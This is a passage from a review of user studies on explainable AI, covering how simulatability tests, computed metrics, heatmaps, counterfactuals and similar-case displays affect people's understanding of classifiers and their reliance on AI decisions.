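In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simulatability test with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong about six. Its explanations were either four similar plates of food or a list of the ingredients it had recognized, and each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

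In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, when judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
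| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task did not indicate that similar plates would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Preferences also reversed between the two tasks. People who judged the meals preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

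They suggest that mental effort explains the difference. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict its answers, but can judge a meal without reading them. Participants in the prediction task rated ingredient lists as more demanding, so those who judged the meals may have accepted the AI's answer without making the effort. This is plausible, but the second experiment did not measure effort.

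The study also shows why controls matter. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with explanations. The AI itself was right 75% of the time, so the group given explanations did no better than the AI alone. The evidence that explanations improved accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Only 18 people worked without AI and 19 saw just its answer, and the test comparing 74% with 68% (p = 0.02) appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. The comparison of similar plates with ingredient lists is sounder, because each person saw both.

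Liao and colleagues suggest asking people whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong, a simplified task that is closer to the decision. An auditor's real task, though, may be to predict the classifier's behaviour, in which case a simulatability test is appropriate.

### Metrics computed without people

Developers of counterfactual methods often evaluate them with computed metrics, such as the number of changed features, instead of human participants. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these metrics agree with people's judgments. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five qualities, including plausibility and satisfaction. The researchers compared the average ratings with seven metrics.

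Across all three datasets, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the ratings, at 0.307. This metric measures how much closer the counterfactual is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class, not human trust. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The results also differed between datasets. A metric of how independent the changed features are of one another correlated negatively with overall ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it, so the difference between the datasets is more reliable than the direction of the preference in either one.

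Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 combinations of the metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, they could reliably detect only large correlations. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could predict their ratings. Nobody used the counterfactuals for a task, so a metric that fails to predict ratings might still predict usefulness.

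### How much an explanation could help

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. They define three quantities:

- **Theoretic value:** the ideal decision-maker's average score with the input, minus the score with only the base rates.
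- **Human-complementary value:** the ideal score with the input, minus the ideal score when only people's unaided decisions are available.
- **Behavioural value:** people's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it.

Suppose that the toy detector's formula gives the true state of every function, that all eight inputs are equally likely, and that a correct answer scores 1. Someone who knows only the base rates should always answer "safe", which scores 5/8 on average. The input allows a perfect score, so the theoretic value is 3/8. A programmer who ignores the detector and flags every function that receives outside data is wrong only about (0, 0, 1), where both checks are in place, and scores 7/8. The human-complementary value is therefore 1/8, which is the most that any explanation can add to this programmer's score. If an explanation prevents half of these mistakes,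 its behavioural value is 1/16.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and output cannot help an ideal decision-maker, who already has all the information in it. It can help people only because they don't make full use of the information they have.

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing people similar reviews raised it by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted *random* words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of LIME's benefit may not have depended on which words it highlighted. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, researchers might have attributed all 10 points to LIME.

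In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their own decisions. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this failure from a pilot study without explanations.

The ideal score is hard to estimate for images and text because nearly every input is unique. Guo and colleagues group similar inputs, so their results depend partly on the grouping. Researchers also have to score each decision, which is easy when labels are right or wrong but much harder when someone wants to contest a refusal.

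### Language models as participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for people by giving 14 models adapted versions of five human studies. For four studies, they measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. For the fifth, a loan study, they checked only whether the models, like people, were more willing to follow advice that required smaller changes.

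| Human study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals improve a classifier by editing its training data | 0.57 |
| People learn about blood alcohol levels (Warren et al.) | 0.71 |
| People predict incomes with a classifier's help | 0.67 |
| People rate how likely they are to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| People rate advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, but the first three studies each compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.5 half the time. The human order is also uncertain. In the blood alcohol study, average accuracy was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, and another sample of people might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues found that models reproduced large human differences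 more often than small ones.

A model that did well in one study could do badly in another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in the blood alcohol and income studies, but scored −0.50 in the study on improving a classifier. Kenny and colleagues left a further task, matching biographies to professions, out of the main results because the models did so well unaided that explanations could add little. They also had to reconstruct some of the original materials. In the income study, their control condition lacked both the classifier's label and the explanation, so comparing against it could not isolate the effect of the explanation.

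Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations before testing them on people. This would save money but could discard good explanations. If explanations help people by making up for limits such as poor memory or short attention, the most helpful ones may be useless to a language model without those limits.

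## Which explanations help people understand the classifier

To test whether people understand a classifier, researchers have to know which image features it uses, and for ordinary photographs they can only estimate this. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) therefore trained a network on artificial images with planted biases and asked people to find the biases.

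### Peekies and Stretchies

The images come from a generator called Two4Two and show two made-up animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs varies in position along the spine, sitting towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and further out in a Stretchy. In a narrow range between the two, both animals are equally likely, so leg position doesn't distinguish them. Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies in this range more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that colour helps predict the class. Where the legs make the class clear, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but block shape adds no information beyond leg position. Background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

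The trained network was right 96.7% of the time. The researchers changed one property at a time to find out what it had learned. The label switched for 41.7% of images when they changed the legs, 7.1% when they changed the animal's colour, 3.9% when they changed the block shape and 2.6% when they changed the background. Changing the background did not move the score in a consistent direction, so the right answer for the background was "irrelevant".

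The main study collected answers from 240 people with academic degrees. The researchers dropped 48 whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **Grid:** 50 images in five columns, ordered by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows in which a single animal changes step by step as its score rises.
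- **Concepts:** patterns that a program had discovered by factorizing the network's activations, each shown as five images with the matching regions highlighted.

The grid is the control because it contains only inputs and outputs. The equivalent for the toy detector would be a list of all eight inputs with their scores. A patient reader could work out the whole rule from that list.

Participants then marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the system, so guessing would have been right half the time.

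| Correct answers | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44), and concepts were much worse (p < 0.001). With counterfactuals, people identified the legs and the colour bias significantly more often than with the grid, but made significantly more mistakes about the background. Sixt and colleagues did not preregister these comparisons of single properties, but they did correct for the number of tests.

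The colour bias was hard to see in the grid because both animals came in both colours. Many participants reasoned that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be the same colour, and most of them missed the bias. A counterfactual alters a single animal, so its colour visibly changes along with the score.

The network used here is invertible, so a program can turn its activations back into an image. To make a counterfactual, the program moved the activations in the direction that raises the score and converted the result into an image. This required no separate image generator, which could have hidden what the network responds to. But it also altered the background slightly, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs. In their written reasons, 21 participants mentioned the background change. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant,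 and the other nine thought the change was too slight to matter. Viewers can't tell from the images how much each visible change contributed to the score, so they can mistake even a tiny side effect for a cause.

The grid's high score for block shape calls for some caution. Cubic blocks tend to occur with Peekies in the data, so they would have appeared mostly on the Peeky side of the grid even if the network had used only the legs. People who answered "relevant" were right about this network, but the grid could not have revealed it if the network had ignored shape. A counterfactual, or any other test that changes only the shape, can show whether the network uses it.

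### When concepts mislead

The concept group scored below the level of guessing, so the display must have misled people. About four in five thought the background was relevant, and about two in three thought the animal's colour was not. The highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal, which could equally have meant that its colour, its shape or the position of its legs was relevant. One participant wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and part of the spine. Thirty-eight people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time.

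This result comes from one discovery method applied to one layer of one network. The five concepts shown correlated only weakly with the network's score (between 0.21 and 0.34), so they may have been poor explanations regardless of how people interpreted them. A method that tests named concepts, such as "blue animal", might have done better, but the study did not include one.

Clearer concept images don't guarantee sound conclusions either. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The explanation for each verdict was five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI was using any property that all five shared with the original and ignoring any that varied. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to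 100.

| Property | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Repeating the same background across concept images made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the AI, even though an instruction video had warned them that concept images can be too similar. The repetition should have lowered the ratings, because an AI that needs the same background to recognize danger will probably fail elsewhere. Only five participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 rated it at least five points higher when the background stayed the same. When the AI ignored the person's distance from the tracks, participants even preferred a repeated background.

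The participants rated performance, and nobody asked them whether the AI used the background. Some may have noticed the repetition but not thought it important. Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced a hard question about the AI with an easier one about which features matter for danger. The participants were also novices, and a developer who has seen networks fail on new backgrounds might react differently. But an auditor gains little from noticing a shortcut without recognizing it as a fault.

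### A correct heatmap is not enough

Heatmaps have the same weakness as the highlighted concepts, because they show where something matters but not which property matters there. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this limits people when the heatmap is known to be right.

The study used curves that wander at random, each with a peak or a valley added at a random position. A simulated AI gave the label A to curves with an added peak and B to curves with an added valley. The random wandering produced similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the heatmap to know which one determined the label. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the added peak or valley by different amounts.

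| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. With fully correct heatmaps, participants fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one near chance. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people in the high cluster. At 70% and 55% accuracy, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right, and both groups did significantly worse than the 100% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit anything from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

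In this experiment, raising a heatmap's faithfulness score from 55% to 70% would have gained users almost nothing, although developers often compare attribution methods by these scores and assume that a higher one means a more useful explanation. However, the faulty heatmaps were all shifted to one side, and scattered errors might do more or less damage. Baer and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps, so they could measure how much people lose when a heatmap gets worse, but not how much they gain from having one.

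*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) did include such a group, and its participants had experience with machine learning. In one task, they chose the better of two networks for detecting trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of the networks on wrongly labelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether a network's label would change when part of the image was blurred.

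People saw no maps, Grad-CAM maps or SmoothGrad maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The study also used artificial maps, drawn by simple rules so that most test images with the same answer had the same highlighting pattern. These ideal maps were meant to show roughly the most that any saliency map could help. Some groups saw maps only with the 32 training examples, and others also saw them with the test questions.

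| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is only weak evidence that maps don't help. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so each group probably had only about six people. Results with the ideal maps, shown throughout, were 8 and 11 points better than without maps, and a larger study might have confirmed a gain of that size. Of the two SmoothGrad results for choosing a network, one is above the result without maps and one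 is below it, which also suggests a lot of noise.

In the blur task, the network's label never changed if it had found no train or bus in the original image. In their written descriptions, 83% of participants without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 33% of those with ideal maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. Some people with Grad-CAM maps instead proposed elaborate theories, for example about the angle of the vehicle. The maps may have drawn their attention away from the labels, which gave a simpler clue. The ideal maps did help people describe the faulty network. Of those who saw them, 42% mentioned its false alarms on other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without maps.

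Showing people a map unrelated to the classifier can be worse than showing them no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining image classifiers, reports an experiment with a network trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw maps of whatever is eye-catching in the image, computed without the network. Participants who saw these irrelevant maps were worse at predicting the network's labels than those who saw no maps. In the hotel-review experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, randomly highlighted words improved people's accuracy. Those participants were judging the reviews and did not need to understand the classifier, so a display that only made them read more carefully could help.

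### Examples from both sides of the boundary

Attributions for a few typical cases don't show where the classifier's decision changes. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding cases near the boundary helps people see this. The 46 participants worked in machine learning or data science, although most had never used tools such as LIME. A network used five features to classify home prices as low, medium or high. People in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things such as crime rates, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

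Participants saw either LIME or SHAP explanations for three homes, one from each class, and then predicted the network's output for two others, both of which it had misclassified. Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. The LIME group got 20 of 48 predictions right and the SHAP group 15 of 44. Both groups then saw explained examples from near the decision boundary, including counterfactuals and misclassified homes, and answered the same questions again. This time the LIME group got 31 right and the SHAP group 23.

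Much of this gain could have come from the study's design. Participants answered the same questions about the same two homes before and after seeing the new examples, and no control group answered them twice without the examples. Seeing misclassified homes may also have taught people to expect mistakes, and the classifier was wrong about both test homes. The results are stronger evidence that even technically trained people performed close to chance after seeing a handful of LIME or SHAP charts.

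Explanations of cases near the decision boundary can also be harder to read. On a separate set of questions about what the features contributed, the SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 for a home that the network classified confidently to 5.55 for one close to the boundary. The LIME group's scores did not differ significantly between the two homes. Participants complained that SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a long bar could mean a tiny contribution. Each condition used only one home, so something else about the homes might explain the drop, but a fixed scale would be an easy improvement.

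Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had a proper control group for counterfactuals. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge somebody to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to the person's weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. In the training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one, in one of three forms:

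- **Counterfactual:** John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- **Causal:** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **Control:** John is over the limit.

They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives average accuracy over both phases and total scores on questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
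|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only significant difference in accuracy was between the counterfactual and control groups (p = 0.003). The counterfactual group gave about two more correct answers in every 40. The data don't show that counterfactuals teach people more than causal explanations do, although people found counterfactuals significantly more satisfying and trustworthy.

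The small gain is not surprising, because each counterfactual covers one person, and participants had to combine many into a rule to predict new cases. In all three groups, accuracy improved between the phases on questions about sex and stomach fullness, which have two values, but not on those about units, weight or drinking time. These results suggest that people find a change of category easier to learn from, though practice alone could account for the improvement, since the control group improved in the same way. Most counterfactual methods treat yes/no and numerical features alike.

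The app's formula is also much simpler than most trained classifiers, and participants may have known something about alcohol beforehand. Sixt and colleagues used images that participants had no prior knowledge of, and found no significant overall advantage for counterfactuals over seeing inputs and outputs. Both studies are compatible with counterfactuals having a modest benefit that depends on what people have to learn.

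### Easy to read, easy to misread

A person can understand everything an explanation contains and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, measured both understanding and unsupported conclusions in an online study of 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The classifiers, a decision tree and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), predicted whether a patient was at high risk of a disease. They were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was faithful.

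Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false. For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin value would raise the predicted risk.

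On the statements that the explanation settled, people were right 85% of the time with the two-feature map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the statements it left open, they did worse with every explanation. The best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Participants often assumed that the features mentioned in a counterfactual were the most important ones, or that a bar chart of overall importance showed how a feature affected one patient.

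Xuan and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are also more misleading. Part of this pattern could come from how people answer when they are unsure. Someone who finds counterfactuals confusing may choose "cannot infer" more often. This would lower their score on statements that can be judged from the explanation and raise it on those that can't, even if they understood the explanation's limits no better. The study also compared only four types of explanation, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others. There is stronger evidence that people rarely recognize what they can't infer from an explanation. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

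People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. With either the bar chart or the model itself as the explanation, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly declined to draw one. The difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

Other studies also found gaps between how well people thought they understood and how well they did. Fifteen of Jalali and colleagues' participants said the questions about the borderline home were easier than those about the home the network classified confidently, and none of the 15 answered the borderline questions correctly. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the explanations corresponded to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with faulty heatmaps had little chance of noticing that the heatmaps weren't helping. Some participants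 also predicted the AI's labels well but described the wrong pattern. People who predict well may therefore have a mistaken theory that would fail on other inputs, and asking them to explain the rule can reveal it.

### Letting people try changes

Most of these studies used fixed displays, so a participant with a theory about the classifier had no way to test it. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people interactive heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for a bird classifier. The participants ranged from beginners to experts in both machine learning and birds, and all had academic or research affiliations. Each tried a static version of every explanation and three interactive ones:

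- **Filtering:** a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- **Overlays:** pointing at a region named the part of the bird, and pointing at a concept marked its place in the image.
- **Counterfactual edits:** menus changed up to six parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wings, and updated the prediction and the explanation.

Participants preferred overlays to both the static version and the counterfactual edits. Overlays also made it easiest to connect regions of the image with parts of the bird. The highlighted concepts in the Two4Two study had failed to help people make this kind of connection. Twelve people said that filtering made explanations less overwhelming.

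Half the participants found the edits overwhelming, because six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds, and one edit could change several parts of the explanation at once. But the edits also helped six participants work out how to read the static concept explanations, by letting them change the bird and watch what happened. Those explanations, in which a line through a concept meant that it was absent from the image, confused sixteen people.

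In 61 of the 72 trials with edits, people changed one part and restored it before trying another. Nobody told them to work this way, but Sixt and colleagues used the same method to establish what their network had learned. On the toy detector, however, this method would not reveal the two missing checks.

Interactivity did not significantly change how well participants said they understood the model. Their actual understanding is unknown, because the explanations were mock-ups and participants only had to identify which parts of the bird an explanation marked as most and least important. Researchers could test whether editing helps people understand a classifier by giving participants the same menus for the Two4Two animals and counting how many find the colour bias.

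## Which explanations help people make better decisions

A loan officer who uses a classifier has to judge whether an applicant will repay, but doesn't need to predict the classifier's next output. An explanation is useful if it helps the officer decide correctly more often than with the classifier's label alone.

### The average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. It reports results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

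| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Label and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Label and explanation, against label alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, the first effect would be about 8 points and the second a little over 1, so most of the benefit comes from the label.

Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, the researchers don't describe how they assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and the interval just includes 0.

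Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects, but these categories are broad. Haag counts Anchor's if-then rules as counterfactuals, although they describe conditions that keep the label the same rather than changes that would alter it. Two displays in one category may also have opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found similarly mixed results. Explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

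### Four styles in one loan task

Few experiments compare several styles on the same task. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications with 11 features. They randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 48:

- no AI
- the AI's label, its confidence in that label and its overall accuracy
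- the same information with the three most similar past applications
- the same information with SHAP scores
- the same information with an Anchor rule
- the same information with three counterfactuals from DiCE

Participants practised on eight loans with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The AI was right on 83% of test data but on only five of the final eight loans, because Cau and Spano wanted enough errors to study overreliance.

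They had predicted that SHAP would produce the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing five hypotheses of this kind, they lowered the threshold for significance from .05 to .01. No explanation style had a significant effect at that level. Counterfactuals came closest (p = .0149), followed by SHAP (p = .0349), and a further pairwise test of the conditions found no significant differences. With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's average.

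The AI's stated confidence made a much clearer difference. The figures below, from Cau and Spano's preprint, show how often people followed the AI on each of the eight loans.

| AI's label | AI's confidence | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90%, 85% |
| Right | Low | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong | High | 85%, 73% |
| Wrong | Low | 72% |

On average, people followed 84% of high-confidence labels and 61% of low-confidence ones. Yet among these eight loans, only two of the four high-confidence labels were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. People with the AI's help made the correct decision 52% of the time, barely better than chance and worse than the AI's 62.5%.

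### What the counterfactuals may have done

Cau and Spano nevertheless say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. The strongest support comes from an exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong labels. In that analysis, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 2.4 (p = .0015).

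Counterfactuals in Cau and Spano's study may have helped people reject wrong labels without making them doubt correct ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. In a statistical model of this kind, the factor of 2.4 applies only to loans that the AI got wrong. For loans it got right, the estimates combine to a factor of about 1.03, or almost no effect. These figures fit this reading better than Cau and Spano's suggestion that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. People may have rejected wrong labels because a label looks less convincing when a trivial change to the application would reverse it.

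This is a promising idea to test on new participants, but the evidence for it is weak. That evidence depends on three wrong labels, and Cau and Spano ran many other comparisons after the planned test failed.

Participants also rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than SHAP scores (p = .015).

The similar applications had no measurable effect, although they looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals. Both displays showed three applications and highlighted the values that differed from the current one. The similar applications were shown with the AI's labels, so participants couldn't see whether the AI had been right about them.

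### Similar cases with their true labels

An earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), did show people the true labels. Most of its 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half used a table of details such as age and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

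Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again with the AI's label, thinking aloud as they decided. Eight cases came with LIME scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with its true label and the label the AI gave it.

| Condition | Incomes judged correctly | Professions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
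| Label and LIME scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Label and two similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone, on the same cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The improvement from no AI to similar cases was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not for incomes (p = 0.07). LIME scores made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either task. They helped people when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong, significantly so for professions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis, where explanations increased reliance on the AI largely when its predictions were wrong.

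Nobody in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues saw the AI's label without an explanation, so the label itself may have caused some of the overreliance. The comparison between similar cases and LIME scores is fairer because each person used both. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly in 34 of 78 decisions with similar cases and in 16 of 78 with LIME scores.

Nearly all of that difference came from one situation, in which the AI had also misclassified both of the similar cases:

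| Similar cases that the AI got wrong | Correct decisions when the AI's new label was wrong |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 of 23 |
| One | 5 of 22 |
| Neither | 9 of 33 |

The AI had never misclassified both similar cases when its label for the new case was right, so seeing two errors was a very reliable warning that the new label was wrong. Without that warning, people caught about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, not much more than with LIME. The similar cases seem to have helped mainly by showing where the AI makes mistakes. Copying the similar cases' true labels would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on professions, so people were not simply doing that.

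The result looks less impressive at the AI's usual error rate. The researchers included extra mistakes in the experiment, but on new data the AI was normally right 80.8% of the time on incomes and 75.4% on professions. If people handled right and wrong labels as they did in the experiment but saw errors only at the usual rate, they would score about 81% on incomes and 76% on professions when shown similar cases. That is better than the 73% they would score on both tasks with LIME, but only about as good as the AI alone.

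### Three ways of overruling the AI

From what participants said as they worked, Chen, Liao and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI:

- **About the answer.** Some people already had a firm view. One ignored the AI's prediction for a truck driver because they knew that such drivers can be well paid.
- **About the features.** Others found something in the explanation that counted against the label. One rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of the two similar people, who were both professors.
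- **About the AI's limits.** Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as two mistakes on similar cases.

LIME scores could weaken the first kind. In the biography task, the text was highlighted in colour, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. In the income task, people using LIME replaced their own correct answer with the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI.

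LIME scores also did little to help people recognize the AI's limits. A label may be unreliable when the scores for and against it nearly balance, but only a few participants noticed this. The scores also often nearly balanced when the AI was right.

Participants did not always recognize which style helped them more. Eleven preferred LIME scores and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred LIME had made more accurate decisions with similar cases.

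### Feature scores for people who know the subject

Wang and Yin (2021) viewed feature scores more favourably after a much larger study, *Are Explanations Helpful?*. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 others to predict whether an area's trees were mainly spruce or fir. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the AI's label. Some also saw one of four explanations: each feature's overall importance to the AI, each feature's contribution to the prediction being made, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

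Wang and Yin found that the effects of explanations differed greatly between two tasks, one about reoffending and one about forests. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Cau and Spano summarize Wang and Yin's results as showing that feature contributions met more of the study's aims than the other explanation styles did when people knew something about the subject.

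Those aims were to help people understand the AI, recognize when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Someone can understand an AI better without making better decisions, so this result doesn't directly contradict the one from Chen, Liao and colleagues. They also list Wang and Yin's study among those in which feature scores led people to follow wrong labels more often.

### Why similar cases helped in only one study

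Although the two studies measured different things, they still disagree about similar cases. The displays were not the same, however:

| Study | Similar cases on the screen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liao and colleagues | The two nearest, with true labels and the AI's labels | People caught more of the AI's mistakes than with LIME |
| Cau and Spano | The three nearest, with the AI's labels only | No measurable effect |
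| Wang and Yin | One from each class, both of which the AI had classified correctly | No evidence of better decisions than with feature scores |

Only the first display could reveal that the AI made mistakes on similar cases. True labels alone would not have changed this in Wang and Yin's study, because they would have matched the AI's labels every time. Likewise, if a programmer learns that the toy detector flagged two similar functions and that reviewers then found both safe, they have good grounds to doubt a new flag. Without the reviewers' verdicts, the same two functions would make the flag look more convincing.

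This is the best explanation of the conflict, but comparing separate studies can't prove it. The first study had few participants, who were highly educated and had to think aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention. In a direct test, everyone would see the same similar cases, but only a randomly chosen group would also see the true labels. Another group could see only a count, such as "the AI was right on four of the ten most similar cases". If the count worked equally well, people would not need to see the cases.

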